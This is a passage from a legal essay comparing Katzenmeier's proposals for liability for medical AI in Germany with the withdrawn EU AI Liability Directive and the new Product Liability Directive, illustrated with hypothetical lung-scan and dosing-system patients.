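This does not contradict his support for easier proof in AI cases, because a presumption differs from a standard of proof. The standard is how convinced the judge must be, while a presumption lets the judge assume one fact once the patient has proved certain others, unless the defendant disproves it. Suppose an expert thinks it 60 per cent likely that poor training data made the software miss the nodule. That would prove the link if "more likely than not" were enough, but it does not meet the ordinary German standard. Under Article 4, the patient would first have had to prove the breach to the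 ordinary standard, and the court could then have presumed the link unless the maker disproved it. The proposal expressly left the standard of proof to national law.

In the statement, Katzenmeier defends rules on the burden of proof because they rest on substantive reasons of justice. His networking argument provides such a reason, since the patient has no control over the network. This suggests he would accept a presumption tied to that problem but reject a general "more likely than not" rule for AI claims, though he does not say so in the statement. Even so, applying Article 4 would have required the kind of rough estimate he distrusts, because a judge would have had to decide whether an influence was "reasonably likely".

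A lower standard of proof would have helped the lung patient. Even with Article 4, she would have had to convince the judge that the delay made her illness worse, and doctors may be unable to say how her tumour would have responded to treatment eight months earlier.

### The withdrawal

Parliament never voted on the directive. In February 2025, the Commission listed it for withdrawal in its work programme for the year, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and said it would consider whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. It formally withdrew the text in October 2025.

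Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of the directive, had wanted to keep it. His adviser Kai Zenner made the case in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), an interview the law firm published between the announcement and the formal withdrawal. Zenner argued that Europe's AI strategy depended on trust, which required a transparent route to redress when something went wrong. *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls the withdrawal a mistake and notes that companies had complained of "more digital red tape". It warns that member states will now make their own rules and that many victims will have little practical redress.

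Injured patients lost less from the withdrawal than these objections suggest. The new Product Liability Directive gives them similar help with proof in claims against manufacturers. In claims against hospitals, they lost the disclosure orders and the presumption, though recital 15 might have kept most patients from using either. The withdrawal also ended the planned review, in which the Commission would have had to consider liability without fault for operators of AI systems.

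## What did Katzenmeier want instead, and does the new Product Liability Directive deliver it?

Katzenmeier's proposals go further than the withdrawn directive. In the 2024 chapter he proposes that manufacturers should have to prove their AI systems were not defective, and that hospitals should pay compensation when a machine they use unlawfully injures someone. He does not go as far as proposing hazard liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), under which someone answers for a dangerous thing or activity even if nobody was careless and nothing was defective. The EU has since adopted a new Product Liability Directive, whose rules apply in Germany from 9 December 2026. It meets much of his demand on manufacturers, but not his demand on hospitals.

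### The programme

Katzenmeier would keep the existing rule that manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. Most German lawyers already call this hazard liability. He disagrees because manufacturers are liable only for selling a defective product, so a company whose sound product injures someone pays nothing.

Katzenmeier wants the manufacturer to have to prove that its software was sound, so that the lung patient would no longer have to find the gap in the training data. The 1985 Product Liability Directive put the burden of proving a defect on the injured person, so only the EU could change it for claims under the Product Liability Act. German judges could change it themselves in ordinary tort law. In a 1968 case about fowl pest, the Federal Court of Justice made manufacturers disprove their own fault. If lawmakers do nothing, Katzenmeier wants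 the courts to make manufacturers of digital products disprove the defect too. An EU expert group (2019) and the German Jurists' Congress (2022) took the same view, while the German government had doubts. Katzenmeier would also make causation easier to prove, because of the networking problem.

He also objects to judging a digital product by its condition on the day of sale. The manufacturer can change it through updates for as long as anyone uses it, so the manufacturer should remain responsible for it throughout that time.

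Katzenmeier would stop hospitals from using the defence in section 831, which lets a principal avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised its assistant properly. He thinks the defence is wrong even for human assistants. The overdose patient would gain most, because a hospital that had bought, maintained and monitored the dosing system faultlessly would still be liable if the system unlawfully injured her. But the chapter gives no test for when a machine's decision is unlawful. If the injury alone is enough, the rule comes close to hazard liability for hospitals. If the system must also have performed worse than it should, the patient may have to prove that.

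Katzenmeier does not settle how manufacturers and hospitals should divide the loss. Manufacturers have more control over the risk, but hospitals benefit from the system, decide when to use it, and are much easier for a patient to identify. He considers the law on road accidents as one model. Under that law, the keeper of the car pays the victim, and the keeper's insurer then claims from the carmaker. He concedes that this indirect route costs more to administer.

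### The case for hazard liability

Wagner wants hazard liability, under which manufacturers pay whenever the specific digital danger causes harm. Claimants would no longer have to prove a defect. The overdose patient would have to show only that the system set the dose and that the dose injured her. Zech also supports hazard liability, and so did the Jurists' Congress.

German law already imposes liability without fault on the keeper of a car and on the maker of a drug whose side effects exceed what is medically acceptable. There is also an economic argument that if the manufacturer does not pay for accidents its system causes, patients do, and the system looks cheaper than it is. A manufacturer that pays for every such accident has a reason to prevent even failures that no court would call a defect.

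Teubner objects on grounds of justice, because the company and the hospital chose an unpredictable system and profit from it, while the patient only suffers the result. He would hold whoever uses an algorithm for their own benefit responsible for its wrongful decisions, rather than adopt hazard liability.

Katzenmeier has three replies to the supporters of hazard liability. The weakest is that Germany could not introduce hazard liability for manufacturers on its own, because the 1985 EU directive fully harmonised product liability. That was correct, but the EU was rewriting the directive when he wrote, and the directive never governed the liability of hospitals.

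He also warns that hazard liability could hold back innovation, because companies would have to pay even when they acted lawfully. He cites speakers at a 2020 legal conference for this but gives no evidence of how large the effect might be. The same objection applies to his own plan for section 831, under which a hospital that lawfully used a well-maintained system would have to pay.

The third reply, which Katzenmeier takes from Teubner, is better. Hazard liability suits objects that are dangerous in themselves, such as cars. An autonomous system is dangerous because it can make a wrong decision even when the computer works as designed. On this view, liability arises from the wrong decision, not from the use of a dangerous object. This fits Katzenmeier's idea of a machine assistant and explains why he would rather amend section 831 than copy the law on cars.

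This would let the overdose patient claim against the hospital, but it puts the autonomy risk on the hospital, which had no influence over the dose. If the system had no defect, the hospital could not pass the cost on to the manufacturer under product liability law. It helps the lung patient less, because software that only marks spots is hardly an assistant. If the manufacturer proved that the software had no defect, and the radiologist had been careful, the patient would bear the loss herself. Katzenmeier's maxim that accidental losses stay where they fall does not address Teubner's objection that someone introduced this risk for their own benefit.

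### Insurance and compensation funds

Another way to help such patients would be to pay them without asking who was responsible. Katzenmeier considers replacing individual liability with a collective scheme modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work, or keeping individual liability and adding a compensation fund. In both cases the patient would have her own claim and would not have to prove which company or doctor caused her injury. Zech favours the insurance model as systems become more connected.

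Katzenmeier accepts that this would make claims much simpler, but he has doubts that go back to his earlier work on medical liability. It is hard to define which injuries the scheme should cover. The lung patient was already ill, so an insurer would still have to decide how much of her condition came from the missed nodule rather than the cancer itself. Anonymous pools also dilute responsibility, which weakens the incentive to prevent harm, and nobody has settled who would finance them. The weaker incentive matters less if the scheme can recover its costs from careless manufacturers and hospitals, but then courts would still have to resolve disputes about defects and fault.

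### What the new directive changes for manufacturers

The EU adopted the new Product Liability Directive, *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, on 23 October 2024. Katzenmeier's chapter discusses only the Commission's 2022 draft, so any comparison of his demands with the final text is an inference, not his own verdict.

The directive keeps defect-based liability, as he wanted, and settles the dispute over whether software is a product. The German bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), treats software, including AI systems, as a product however the manufacturer supplies it. The only exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

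Information is still not a product. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Wagner, 2026), an expert opinion for the Bundestag, gives the example of a chatbot whose grossly wrong medical advice damages someone's health, and concludes that product liability does not apply. Product liability should still cover the lung software, because the patient complains that a detection tool failed to detect. Clinical decision support that writes a recommendation in sentences looks more like the chatbot, and courts will have to decide whether product liability covers it.

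The new rules largely meet Katzenmeier's demand for responsibility after the sale. Under section 8 of the bill, a court judges the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Such a manufacturer cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was sound when sold if the defect lies in the software, in an update, or in the lack of an update needed for safety. The maker of a dosing system that learned to give unsafe doses on the ward would therefore lose its best argument, that the system was safe when sold. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a recital of the directive holds manufacturers responsible for harmful behaviour that they designed a product to be able to develop. This is close to Teubner and Zech's view that unpredictability is the designers' choice. However, releasing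 a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

Under the new directive, a manufacturer is still not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered, although the relevant period now includes the time when the manufacturer still controlled the product. The directive gives governments a limited option to drop this defence for certain products, which Wagner advised Germany not to use. He writes that no manufacturer is known to have succeeded with the defence in 40 years. This suggests that Katzenmeier, who lists it among the obstacles patients face, may have overrated it. But few products in those 40 years behaved in ways their makers could not predict, so the maker of an autonomous dosing system could be the first to succeed.

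The bill also helps with the networking problem. If a defective component makes a product defective, the makers of both are liable, provided that the product's manufacturer built in or connected the component, or agreed to someone else doing so. A component can be another device or a digital service. Suppose the dosing system gave an overdose because a defective monitor sent it false readings. If the dosing system's maker had approved the connection, the patient could sue that maker without first working out which device had failed. She could not do this if the hospital had connected the monitor without the maker's approval.

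### Why the new presumptions are not a reversed burden

Katzenmeier's central demand was that manufacturers should have to disprove the defect, but the directive does not go that far. Article 10 still requires the injured person to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though in several situations the court must presume one of these facts unless the manufacturer disproves it.

The court must presume a defect if any of the following applies:

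- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it
- the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm

Once a defect is established, the court presumes the causal link if the harm is typical of such a defect. If the product is so complex that the patient would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, she has to show only that the defect or link is likely. The recitals mention machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. She does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

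Under Article 9, on disclosure, a patient who has sued and made her claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can in turn ask for evidence from her, which addresses cep's complaint about the withdrawn proposal. But Article 9 gives her no right to evidence before she sues or from companies she is not suing, both of which the withdrawn proposal would have offered.

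Article 10 and a general reversal of the burden of proof lead to different results when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything, and the court's expert still cannot tell whether the software missed the nodule because of poor training data or because every detector misses some. The manufacturer would lose under Katzenmeier's rule because it had not proved that the software was sound, whereas the patient would lose under Article 10 because she had not shown that a defect was likely.

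His rule would not make manufacturers pay for every miss. A company could rebut the claim with good test results for patients like her, which it is better placed than she is to produce. Katzenmeier himself noted in a footnote to his chapter that the Commission's 2022 draft eased proof and adjusted the standard of proof instead of reversing the burden. The word "likely" also introduces the kind of rough probability he criticised in his 2026 statement on malpractice claims.

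Wagner points out that the directive's wording is contradictory on breaches of safety rules. One provision treats a product that lacks the legally required safety as defective, while another only presumes a defect, which the manufacturer could then disprove. He expects the EU Court of Justice to settle the question. According to the introduction to the conference volume *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (Ebers, Gsell and colleagues, 2025), its contributors largely agree that the rules on disclosure and proof bring new uncertainties.

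### When the rules start in Germany

The government sent its bill to the Bundestag on 25 February 2026. In April, the medical technology association BVMed still expected parliament to finish by the end of May, according to its slides *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), but the vote came only in October. The new act applies from 9 December, the directive's deadline, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

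The new directive will take years to reach most patients, because it covers only products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which the Europäische Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Without the correction, neither the old directive nor the new one would have covered a product released on 9 December. Software that a hospital already uses stays under the old rules, unless a later update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. Which date counts for software may also be disputed, for example if a company first released a version in 2025 and a hospital licenses it in 2027.

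### The lung scan under the new rules

If the lung software came onto the market after the cut-off date, the patient's claim against its maker would be much stronger than before. She could sue and ask the court to order the maker to disclose the make-up of the training data, the test results for patients like her, and reports of similar misses. If the maker refused to comply, the court would presume a defect.

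If it complied, she would still need more than her own missed nodule, because a single miss is not an obvious malfunction. Under the bill, courts would have to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, which fits software for finding cancer, but this is one factor among several. Her best evidence would be test results showing that the software performed worse on patients like her than its maker had promised. Such a shortfall could breach the Medical Device Regulation, which requires software to perform reliably for its intended purpose. She could not rely on the AI Act's rules on training data before August 2028. If she could not prove a breach, she could use the fallback and argue that a defect was likely.

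The new directive's presumption of causation goes further than the one in the withdrawn directive, which extended only to the software's output. A cancer that grows undetected is the typical result of a defective cancer detector, so the court could presume that the defect caused the patient's harm. She would still have to prove the harm itself, and it is unclear how far the presumption would help her show that the eight-month delay had made her illness worse. The manufacturer could try to prove that her prognosis would have been the same without the delay, or that the radiologist would have dismissed the nodule even if the software had marked it.

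The radiologist's part in the error would not reduce what the company owes the patient, because under section 14 of the bill a manufacturer remains fully liable even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the damage. The directive also has no counterpart to recital 15 of the withdrawn proposal, which excluded harm where AI only advised a person. If the company instructed radiologists to read the scan first and the patient's radiologist did not, the company might argue that the hospital had misused the software. But courts must consider any use that was reasonably foreseeable, and a company can easily foresee that busy radiologists will look mainly at the marks.

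### The gap that remains for hospitals

None of this helps her against the hospital. The directive covers manufacturers, importers and some other companies in the supply chain, but not those who treat patients with the product. She would still have to prove that the radiologist fell below the medical standard, without the new disclosure right or the presumptions. The directive doesn't help the overdose patient against the hospital either, because it does not change section 831, so the hospital keeps the defence that Katzenmeier wanted to remove.

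Hospitals that act as manufacturers are an exception. Under the bill, anyone who substantially changes a product without its maker's consent and then puts it into service is liable as the manufacturer of the changed product. A hospital that retrained the lung software on its own scans could fall under this rule, and one that developed its own software might too.

Germany could close the rest of the gap without waiting for the EU. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a case about a 13-year-old burned by a heated mattress during surgery, the EU Court of Justice held that the old directive allowed a French rule making public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment, as long as the manufacturer could still be held liable. The same reasoning would allow the German legislature to remove the defence in section 831, or to introduce the hazard liability for hospitals that Katzenmeier's plan comes close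 to.
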